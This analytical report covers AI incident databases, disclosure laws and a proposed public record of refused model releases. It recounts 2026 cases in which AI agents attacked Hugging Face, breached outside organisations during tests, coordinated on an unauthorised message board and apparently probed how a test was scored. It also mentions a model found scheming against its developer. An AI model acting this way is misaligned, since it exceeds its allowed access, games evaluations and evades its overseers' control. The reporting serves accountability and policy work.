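The incident number on the AI Incident Database front page slightly overstates how many incidents the database contains, because editors retire a number when they find a duplicate. The database has still grown quickly. Two years earlier, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gave a total of just over 750.

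*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined both lists with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, which also covers controversies about algorithms. The researchers removed hazards, duplicates and events in which AI had not contributed to any harm. This left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. The monitor now has more than twice as many entries as the combined list, so more than half of its entries must be hazards, duplicates, later additions or events in which the researchers judged that AI had not contributed to harm. The combined list probably still contains some duplicates, because the researchers kept records separate when they were unsure whether they described the same incident. They preferred leaving a duplicate to losing an incident through a wrong merge.

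They also tested how reliably incidents can be classified. A language model labelled every incident, and a human independently labelled 100 of them. Their agreement was 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two language models agreed less well (0.66 to 0.84) about which organisation had been using the system, which a regulator would want to know first. High agreement also shows only that the labels match the articles, so if a newspaper wrongly blames a chatbot, the human and the model will both repeat the error.

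*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points to three database entries that might not count as AI incidents, depending on the definition, and recommends auditing the databases regularly.

### Which incidents reach the lists

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a database. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

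Small differences at each filter compound into a large difference in what reaches the database. Suppose two kinds of incident are equally common. The first is dramatic and has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, so 53% of cases reach the database (0.9⁶). The second is hard to notice and has a 50% chance at each filter, so 1.6% do (0.5⁶). A reader would see 34 of the first kind for every one of the second and might conclude that the second hardly ever happens.

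The framework predicts that the first kind of incident will be sudden, new and obviously caused by AI, with an articulate, English-speaking victim. A typical example is a chatbot saying something shocking to an American customer.

The country figures fit this prediction. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that the United States accounts for 46.9% of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, the United Kingdom for 6.5% and China for 5.9%. Americans may well experience more AI incidents than most people because they use a lot of AI, but these figures don't show how much of the US share is due to that and how much is due to collecting incidents mostly from English-language news.

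*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that a single prolific submitter often supplies many of the articles about an incident. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for articles when they found nothing new in them or ran out of time. The number of articles attached to an incident is therefore a poor measure of how much attention it received.

The number of recorded incidents depends partly on how hard someone looks for them. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes how reports of fake election videos led him to search backwards through the Kosovan press. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search made the database less dependent on English-language news, but it suggests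 that similar searches in dozens of other countries would find many more cases.

Incident records also tend to miss harms that develop gradually or that people hide. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that when a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely a specific event that anyone could report. All of its cases entered the record through an adult, such as a journalist or a lawyer. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) adds that people who use AI at work or school without permission tend to hide it, so such misuse may be common but almost absent from the records.

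### Missing near misses

Near misses are probably the most serious omission for anyone who wants to judge deployment reviews. Atherton and McGregor accept near harm but define it narrowly. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. Yet a developer assessing its safeguards would learn a lot from the second case, especially if the robot had shut itself down 50 times that month.

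The guide also presumes that errors confined to testing are outside the database's scope. The faults that led OpenAI to refuse GPT-6.1 Astra would not qualify unless they had affected somebody outside the tests. This rule is sensible for a record of real-world harm, but it means the database cannot also serve as a record of failed reviews.

In other fields, near misses far outnumber accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows the ratio for AI. If it were ten to one, a list of harmful events would include fewer than a tenth of the events a developer could have learned from.

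Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved told American investors in official filings, and found that the companies had reported only 33 (1.7%). For half of the incidents, the filings in force before and after the event did not mention even the general type of risk. Filings mentioned the type of risk in 67% of cases where a system failed or was attacked, but in only 2% of cases where society at large was harmed, for example by political disinformation.

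The filings exist to tell investors about financial risks, so these omissions do not show that anyone broke the law. The study excludes companies that are not publicly traded. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Google's owner, Alphabet, but had no filings to compare.

### Who disclosed the breaches of 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into, or tried to break into, the systems of several outside organisations during tests. The dates show who told the public about these incidents and how long they took to do so.

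| Incident | When it happened | First public account | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | 11–13 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | During tests dating back to April | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Agents run by Trajectory Labs, a safety-testing firm, targeted the research organisation Epoch AI | Late October | By 15 November | Epoch AI |

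In two of the three cases, the public first learned of the incident from its target. Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that discovery to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. OpenAI could not have warned Hugging Face before then, because its monitoring had not led it to the cause. A rule requiring companies to report incidents promptly after discovery would not have produced an earlier warning.

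The Anthropic case took much longer to become public. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests had been set up wrongly. At least 13 weeks passed between the earliest test and the announcement. If the organisations had noticed the breaches and gone to the press, the public would have known sooner. As it was, disclosure depended on Anthropic searching its own records and publishing what it found.

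In the third case, Epoch AI says the first of three events took place without its approval and without warning from Trajectory. Epoch chose not to name the models or their developers because it had not verified which were involved. The AI Incident Database records the event, but readers who use it to compare developers could not attribute the event to any of them.

### What an independent investigation added

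Two reports on the Hugging Face attack came out on 26 August, just over six weeks after it ended. OpenAI wrote one, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their report. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

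OpenAI's report was the natural source for what the company knew and when, such as the discovery on 20 July. The outside investigators concentrated on the agents. They reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI initially said that its agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The difference affects what a developer should fix. Storing the answers somewhere safer can address attempts to steal them, but if agents have learned to look for weaknesses in whatever scores them, the developer may have to change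 how it trains them.

But the investigation had limited independence. According to Greenblatt's summary, the figure of 1,200 agents covers 7 to 13 July, the period that OpenAI had defined as the incident. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

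The comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board sets a high standard. According to Wei and Heim, the board investigates accidents but has no power to regulate, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. Its investigators do not have to accept a company's view of when an accident began. Six days of access still produced findings that the public would otherwise have had to get from OpenAI or go without.

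METR wants companies to log every case of agent misbehaviour and to let independent researchers investigate the worst cases, or at least review the company's investigation. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Many such incidents will be missing from the public lists if they had no effect outside the company.

### Why a count is not a rate

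Incident databases, like lists of refused models, lack the totals needed to calculate a rate, such as miles driven or conversations held. An early ranking in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* attributed 28 incidents in the AI Incident Database to Google and 12 to Cruise, a robotaxi company. Billions of people use Google's products, while Cruise's entire fleet was only 950 vehicles when it recalled their software in 2023. The incident counts therefore don't show how dangerous Google's products were compared with Cruise's.

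Trends over time are no easier to read. The number of recorded incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often it causes harm and how much of the harm gets reported, and all three can change at once. Here is an invented example:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Harmful incidents per million uses | 1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 1,500 |
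| Share reported | 5% | 8% |
| Recorded incidents | 50 | 120 |

The number of recorded incidents rises by 140% even though each use has become half as risky. A newspaper report of that increase and a developer's claim that its product is twice as safe would both be accurate.

Changes in reporting can also raise or lower incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, notes that people report more incidents when AI is in the news, but that journalists lose interest in individual failures as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much stronger, according to the study. The first effect also occurred in aviation, where news coverage per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 while fatal accidents became rarer, according to research cited in *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026).

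The OECD partly deals with this by reporting incidents as a share of all AI news. It says on its website that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of AI coverage. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* similarly sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and compares their shares of coverage. These are fair measures of what journalists write about, but they do not measure risk. More articles about AI company profits, for example, would lower the share of incidents without making anybody safer.

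The way the database counts incidents can also make its totals misleading. Its rules allow a coordinated campaign to be a single incident, so the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 agents could count the same as a student posting a fake image. The rules also favour separate records when the victims and dates differ, so the three Anthropic breaches could count as three incidents. A ranking based on these totals would put Anthropic behind OpenAI for reasons that have little to do with how serious the incidents were.

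### Estimating the hidden total from two lists

If two lists of incidents overlap, researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any real database. One list has 60 incidents and another has 40, and 12 incidents appear on both. The first list therefore contains 12 of the second list's 40 cases, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total must be:

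60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists together contain 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so the estimate implies that 112 are on neither.

The method works only if being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other, which is a poor assumption when both lists come from the same newspapers. Suppose there were 400 incidents and the press covered 200 of them. If the first list picked up 30% of the covered incidents (60) and the second independently picked up 20% (40), they would share 6% of the 200, or 12 incidents. The estimate would again be 200, which is the number the press covered and half the true total.

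If the two lists had sampled all 400 incidents evenly, they would have shared only six, and the formula would have given the right answer (60 × 40 ÷ 6 = 400). Because both lists rely on the same press, they share twice as many incidents, which halves the estimate. The error could be far larger, since the lists would look the same and the estimate would still be 200 even if the press had missed 2,000 incidents.

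Mistakes in matching can instead make the estimate too high. If the two lists describe the same event in different words and a researcher recognises only eight of the 12 shared cases, the estimate rises to 300. Chance also matters when the overlap is this small. An overlap of nine would have given an estimate of 267, and one of 15 would have given 160.

A list from a different kind of source would help with the main problem, which adding more newspapers would not solve. The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit directly. A court may hear about a harm that no journalist noticed, but lawsuits also attract journalists, so these lists would not be fully independent of press coverage. Until such a list exists, an estimate from two press-based lists is best read as a rough minimum.

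### Confidential reports in aviation

Airlines have a much older system for learning about near misses. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million confidential reports of safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates American aviation, but it chose NASA, which cannot punish airlines, to run the system. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use a report against the person who sent it.

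The system collects reports of near misses, which the AI databases lack, such as two aircraft that came too close and then landed safely. But these reports cannot be used to calculate how often such events happen, because NASA does not know how many go unreported. A rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous or that pilots trust the system more. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* cites a statistical study of American airlines which found that past accidents help to predict later voluntary reporting, so the number of reports partly reflects alarm over recent accidents. It also cites interviews in which pilots in Greece said that fear of blame, stigma and damage to their careers discouraged reporting.

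Wei and Heim consider aviation's confidential reporting system a success because it regularly warns the industry about hazards and has uncovered information unavailable elsewhere. This is good evidence that people learned from the system, but weaker evidence that it prevented crashes. Aircraft, training and air traffic control all changed over the same decades, and no similar airline industry operated without confidential reporting as a comparison.

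NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for American railways, modelled on its aviation system. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. The railway system had a similar legal design and a similarly trusted operator, so these features are evidently not enough if companies see no benefit in joining.

AI developers might behave more like the railways. The developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no staff unions to help run a reporting scheme. Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where a report about two unnamed aircraft could have come from any of thousands of pilots. A detailed report about an unreleased frontier model could probably have come from only a few companies.

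### Compulsory crash reports for automated vehicles

Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. This avoids one of the main faults of a voluntary system, which is that companies can choose not to report incidents to avoid bad publicity.

A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Some manufacturers receive data automatically from their cars after a collision, while others may have to wait for a customer, the police or a journalist to tell them. Suppose two companies' cars each have 100 crashes that the order covers, but the first company detects 90 and the second detects 30. The first will appear three times as dangerous because it detected more of its crashes, and it would improve its apparent record by monitoring less.

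The order also does not require companies to publish how many miles their vehicles drove, so the reports alone do not give a crash rate. Some robotaxi operators publish mileage separately, which makes a comparison possible. For driver assistance, a researcher would need to know how far people drove with the system on, which usually only the manufacturer knows.

It is hard to tell whether the order has made roads safer, because no comparable reports exist from before it began in 2021 and the number of automated vehicles has changed greatly since. Individual crashes have led to repairs, such as Cruise's recall after an accident in October 2023. But Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure itself.

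Other compulsory systems provide better evidence. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Wei and Heim cite research that found identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% after laws made companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. In both cases somebody could measure the harm independently of the reports. A fall in reported breaches would have been ambiguous, since companies might have been reporting fewer of them.

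The wording of the duty also affected the results. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. An AI reporting law that exempted everything that happened during testing could have a similar gap and miss incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began as a test.

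## What the law requires developers to report and who can read it

None of the five main sets of rules on advanced AI requires a developer to tell the public about a model it tested, found deficient and never released. Officials may hear about the model if the company uses it internally or it causes a serious incident, but most of what they receive stays confidential.

Three American states have adopted closely related laws: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025); New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026); and Illinois's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.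 As of December 2026, only the California law is in force.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What becomes public | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Release | By release | The public | Safety framework and release report | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Office of Emergency Services; police or another safety authority if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | | |
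| New York, RAISE Act | Release | By release | The public | Safety framework and release report | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
| | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a safety authority if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 | | |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Release | By release | The public | Release report; safety framework and redacted audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027 |
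| | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a safety authority if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly report from 2029 | | |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Two weeks | European Commission | List of the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
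| | Release | By release, with limited exceptions | European Commission | Summary, where needed to reduce risk | | |
| | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | European Commission | Nothing automatically | | |
| China, generative AI measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Safety assessment and filing before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | List of services that completed filing | Warnings, suspension, and fines under other laws | August 2023 |

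The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. EU fines can also be much larger. A developer with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined €600 million, whereas $1 million would be trivial for a company of that size. The three states' fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so a smaller company must report an incident but faces no such fine if it doesn't.

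### Models that are never released

The three state laws require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving the model to outside evaluators does not count as deployment, so a developer can build a model, have several organisations test it, get terrible results and shelve it without having to publish a report. Releasing a model to a few chosen customers does count, and requires a report.

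Release reports contain some of what a negative review record would need. In them, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. But the developer has to summarise only the assessments of the model it is releasing, so it can omit the failure of an earlier version that it never offered to anyone.

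| Rules | Shelved and not used | Shelved but used inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Nobody must be told, unless a critical safety incident occurred | The state must receive summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| EU | The Commission may have to be told that the model exists, but not that it failed | Depends on whether the use is essential to a product or service for others |
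| China | Nobody must be told | Nobody must be told, if the public has no access |

The EU comes closest to requiring notice of a model's existence. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. That can happen long before release. However, the Act defines a provider as a company that places a model on the market, so it is unclear whether the duty covers a model that the company never intends to sell. Even if it does, the company would not have to notify the Commission again if the model failed its review.

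China's rules exempt companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The government's list names only the services that completed the process, so when a service is missing, an outsider can't tell whether officials turned it down, its developer gave up, or nobody applied. The FDA's list of authorised AI devices also doesn't show why a device is missing.

OpenAI therefore had no duty under California law to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra when it refused to release the model in September. It did choose to comment, and SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, including unreleased ones, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Grossman thought a ban on lying could be enough for a seller of apples, but his buyers knew that the box of apples existed,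 whereas the public may not know about an unreleased model.

Large developers could create a stronger duty for themselves by promising in their published safety frameworks to announce every refused model. California can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, so breaking that promise would violate state law. The company could still remove the promise if it published the new framework and a justification within 30 days. But the risk of a fine gives its lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework.

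SB 53 also leaves the main safety standards to the companies. A framework must describe how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law does not prescribe those thresholds, so a regulator can check only whether the developer followed its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the law to a 2024 bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before convening a group of experts to devise a new approach.

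### Models used internally

The states separately require large developers to send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the state in writing. New York and Illinois require officials to agree to the change, which makes it harder for a developer to extend the interval from three months to a year.

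These summaries are the most likely way for a state to learn about a refused model, but a refused model can still go unreported. The duty covers only the assessments a developer makes, and the states set no minimum number or depth. A company that wanted to report less could assess less, as the economic models of forced disclosure predict, provided it still followed its own framework. A summary covering all internal models together might also omit that one of them had failed a release review.

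The EU's code of practice requires a report on a released model to describe the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", according to Charnock and colleagues. A refused model used only by staff has no such report. A recital to the AI Act, which guides its interpretation, excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a refused model to write code for its next product could argue about whether this exclusion applied.

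Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose, for example, how long internal models work without human direction and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They also suggest that developers report some test scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A state official with those figures could notice that a company was giving a refused model more freedom, but none of the three state laws guarantees that a summary will include them.

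### Which incidents count

All three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
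- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The theft of a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to release would not qualify under the first category until somebody was hurt. The whistleblower part of California's SB 53 uses a broader definition that includes property damage. Under the EU code, developers should make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt.

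The fourth category matters most for failed reviews because it requires no injury and can apply to an unreleased model. But it excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion would have covered the deception Apollo found when it tested the early Claude Opus 4 checkpoint for scheming. The company might have to report the same behaviour if it occurred during ordinary coding work there.

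The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of hacking ability, which was not obviously designed for that purpose, so the exclusion might not apply. California would still have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack on an outside company does not by itself fit any of the categories, so a developer could plausibly conclude that an attack by hundreds of agents was not a reportable incident.

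Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois deadline matches New York's and is much shorter than California's. California's 15 days run from the discovery of the incident, while Illinois's 72 hours run from when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so an Illinois developer can't gain time by postponing a formal conclusion. New York's 72 hours run from either that point or the developer's own determination that an incident occurred, and the law doesn't specify which applies if they differ. Suppose engineers learn the facts on Monday and a committee declares an incident on Friday. The report is due on Thursday in Illinois, but a developer in New York might argue that it has until the following Monday.

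### Reports to officials and public records

The public may be unable to read even a detailed report to an authority. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal use from its Public Records Act, so journalists have no right under that act to see them. The California Legislature justified the exemption by saying that publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries of internal use. The office or the attorney general may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

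This arrangement helps officials much more than it helps hospitals or other developers, and outsiders cannot check whether officials read a report and acted on it.

New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, although the New York text appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports on internal use made under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably follow the evident intention, but someone seeking the reports could argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

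California's Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature and the governor its first anonymised report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report is due from 1 January 2027. It could show how many incidents the office reviewed and perhaps what kinds they were. It will not name the developers, and the law does not require it to cover refused models, near misses outside the four categories or the summaries of internal use. It also need not give the number of models in use, which readers would need to calculate an incident rate.

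If the report mentions five incidents, they could all involve one company or five different companies, and those possibilities call for very different responses. If it mentions none, there may have been no incidents, or developers may have failed to notice them or decided that the definition did not apply. Even a short description could identify the company involved, which gives officials a reason to remove more detail.

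The reports will also be slow to appear. If a developer discovers an incident on 10 January 2027 and tells California by the deadline of 25 January, the public may not see even an anonymised reference to it until 2028. From 2029 all three states will publish such reports, and one incident could appear in each of them. A reader who adds up the totals could then count two incidents as six, and because the names are removed, nobody outside government could reliably match the entries.

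New York and Illinois will also publish lists of large developers that have filed disclosure statements. These registers list companies, not models or reviews, so they don't provide the missing totals needed to calculate rates. New York's office has the power to consider further reporting or publication requirements, including for information after incidents, so it might be able to improve the public record without a new statute.

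### Audits and whistleblowers

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and release reports, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

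An auditor could see the files on refused models, because a framework must cover the review of assessments before release or extensive internal use. But the published report will probably contain more about models that were wrongly approved than about those that were rightly refused. The auditor should describe deviations from the developer's rules, such as releasing a model in breach of its own threshold, and a refusal that follows those rules is not a deviation.

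SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company. They must reasonably believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The provision does not mention journalists, so employees who speak to the press about unreleased models can't rely on it. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly report on these disclosures. It might reveal that staff were worried without identifying the model.

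### Who gets to test first

Governments can also learn about a deficient model by testing it themselves. The European Commission can demand access to evaluate a general-purpose model on the EU market, but the UK's AI Security Institute depends on developers' consent.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them, according to *Politico*'s sources. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and concerned models launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior American official said the request was justified because the developers are American companies, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had responded to Kelly by the time of publication.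 Anthropic had now declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

A second tester is most useful before release, while the developer can still decide not to release the model. The institute's findings on GPT-6 Astra, for example, conflicted with OpenAI's own. If the institute has to wait until after launch, such findings can lead to a repair or a withdrawal but not to a refused release. There is still a reasonable case for letting the country where a model was built see it first, especially if the model can find serious software flaws.

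California's SB 53 would not settle the dispute, because it requires a release report to state how far outside evaluators were involved, but not which evaluators the developer turned away or why. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government, so a testing contract with a strong secrecy clause could limit what the state learns.

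### Voluntary schemes and the FRONTIER Act

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Under those terms, the auditor and the committee could know that a model had been refused without the public finding out, and no court could enforce the accord.

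Two weeks earlier, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing a more demanding arrangement, an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers under government oversight. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and it publishes their disciplinary histories. An AI body could copy FINRA's testing and rule-making without publishing such histories, so the comparison alone does not mean that failures would be publicly recorded.

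Elon Musk proposed that developers, including three or four Chinese companies, test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill to find faults and a motive to report them, but also a motive to exaggerate. The company being tested would also worry about its trade secrets.

The FRONTIER Act would require developers of frontier models to embed outside evaluators. It was still a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives when OpenAI endorsed it in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for evaluators with "employee-like access" who could check whether companies kept their safety commitments, and OpenAI has since signed its own agreements with four organisations. A statute would make it harder for a company to end such an arrangement after an unwelcome finding.

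Embedded evaluators would know about refused models that no state report mentions, but whether anyone else found out would depend on the evaluators' right to publish. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. She said mandatory repairs and a way to tell outside stakeholders about failed safety checks were among the things still missing. She is right to treat these as separate from testing, because evaluators could test models well and still have nobody to send their findings to.

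### Duties to investors

Securities law could force a listed developer to disclose a refused release, but only in limited circumstances. American companies have no general duty to publish everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that pure silence does not violate the main anti-fraud rule, though a half-truth can. If a company had told investors that a model would launch in October and later decided to shelve it, repeating the October date would be misleading, but a company that had never mentioned the model would usually have nothing to correct.

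The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and its likely size. The same refusal could be immaterial at a large company but material at a small one. If the refused model would have brought in $300 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $300 billion in annual revenue, but 30% for one with $1 billion.

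Describing a known problem as only a possibility can also mislead investors. In 2018 Google found a flaw in its Google+ social network that had exposed users' private data, but did not announce it. Its parent, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to pursue a claim that this was misleading. By the same reasoning, a publicly traded developer that warned that its models "could" escape their controls might face a similar claim if one had already escaped and the escape was material.

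Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are listed in the United States, but each earns so much from other products that a single refused model may not be material. Hong Kong has a broader duty, which requires listed companies to disclose price-sensitive inside information as soon as reasonably practicable, with exceptions that include trade secrets. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that depend heavily on their models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so either could find it much harder to keep a refusal private.

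OpenAI was not publicly traded when Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with company filings. A private company does not file the same regular public reports as a listed one, although it still may not defraud investors who buy its shares. It could tell investors about a refused model under a confidentiality agreement, so they would know more about the model than the company's customers do.

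## How a public record of failed reviews could be designed

The three American state laws require a developer to publish a report only on the models it releases. Extending that duty to refusals would still leave a gap, because a developer could stop a review just before it failed and truthfully say that it had refused nothing. A useful record has to start when a review opens and keep tracking the model after a decision is made.

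### When an entry starts

A developer should open an entry when it picks a checkpoint for a review that could change who may use the model. OpenAI already describes reviews of this kind, so it would not need to define a new point at which to open entries. On the day the review began, the developer would send the record keeper the checkpoint's identity, the proposed use and the pre-registered test plan, and it could not delete the entry afterwards.

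Suppose a developer opens 12 reviews in a year, approves eight models, refuses one and abandons three reviews without a decision. A list of formal refusals would contain one model, and readers would not know that the outcome of any other review was in doubt. A record of all 12 reviews would show that between one and four of the models fell short (8% to 33%), depending on why the developer abandoned the three reviews.

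Developers might respond by testing informally and opening a review only when they expected a pass. To limit this, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power should get an entry once staff have used it for 30 days. If nobody has opened a review, the entry's status would read "in use, no review". A yearly total of all models trained above that limit would include those that nobody used or reviewed.

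Only the checkpoint under review needs an entry in the record. A developer may save hundreds of checkpoints of one model, and listing them all would make the record unreadable.

### Who writes it and when the public sees it

The developer has to write most of the entry because it holds the results, but somebody else should number and date it. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) argue that a government agency should run a registry of AI models itself, with little outsourcing. They point to Boeing, which certified parts of its own aircraft, and to the credit-rating agencies that regulators relied on before the 2008 financial crisis, and they want officials to gain expertise by doing the work. These are good reasons, but the FDA's unexplained pauses show that a government can stop publishing too. The law should therefore set the deadlines and require a running count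 of overdue entries. The exact number of days is a matter of judgement, but a timetable could look like this:

| Event | When the developer must file | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Review opens | The same day | One more review in a quarterly total for all developers |
| Developer decides | Within 14 days | A short entry, 30 days after the decision |
| 180 days pass without a decision | No filing needed | A short entry marked "undecided" |
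| The model's use or remedy changes, or a new version replaces it | Within 30 days | An updated entry |
| Somebody finds an error | Within 14 days | The old and new text, side by side |

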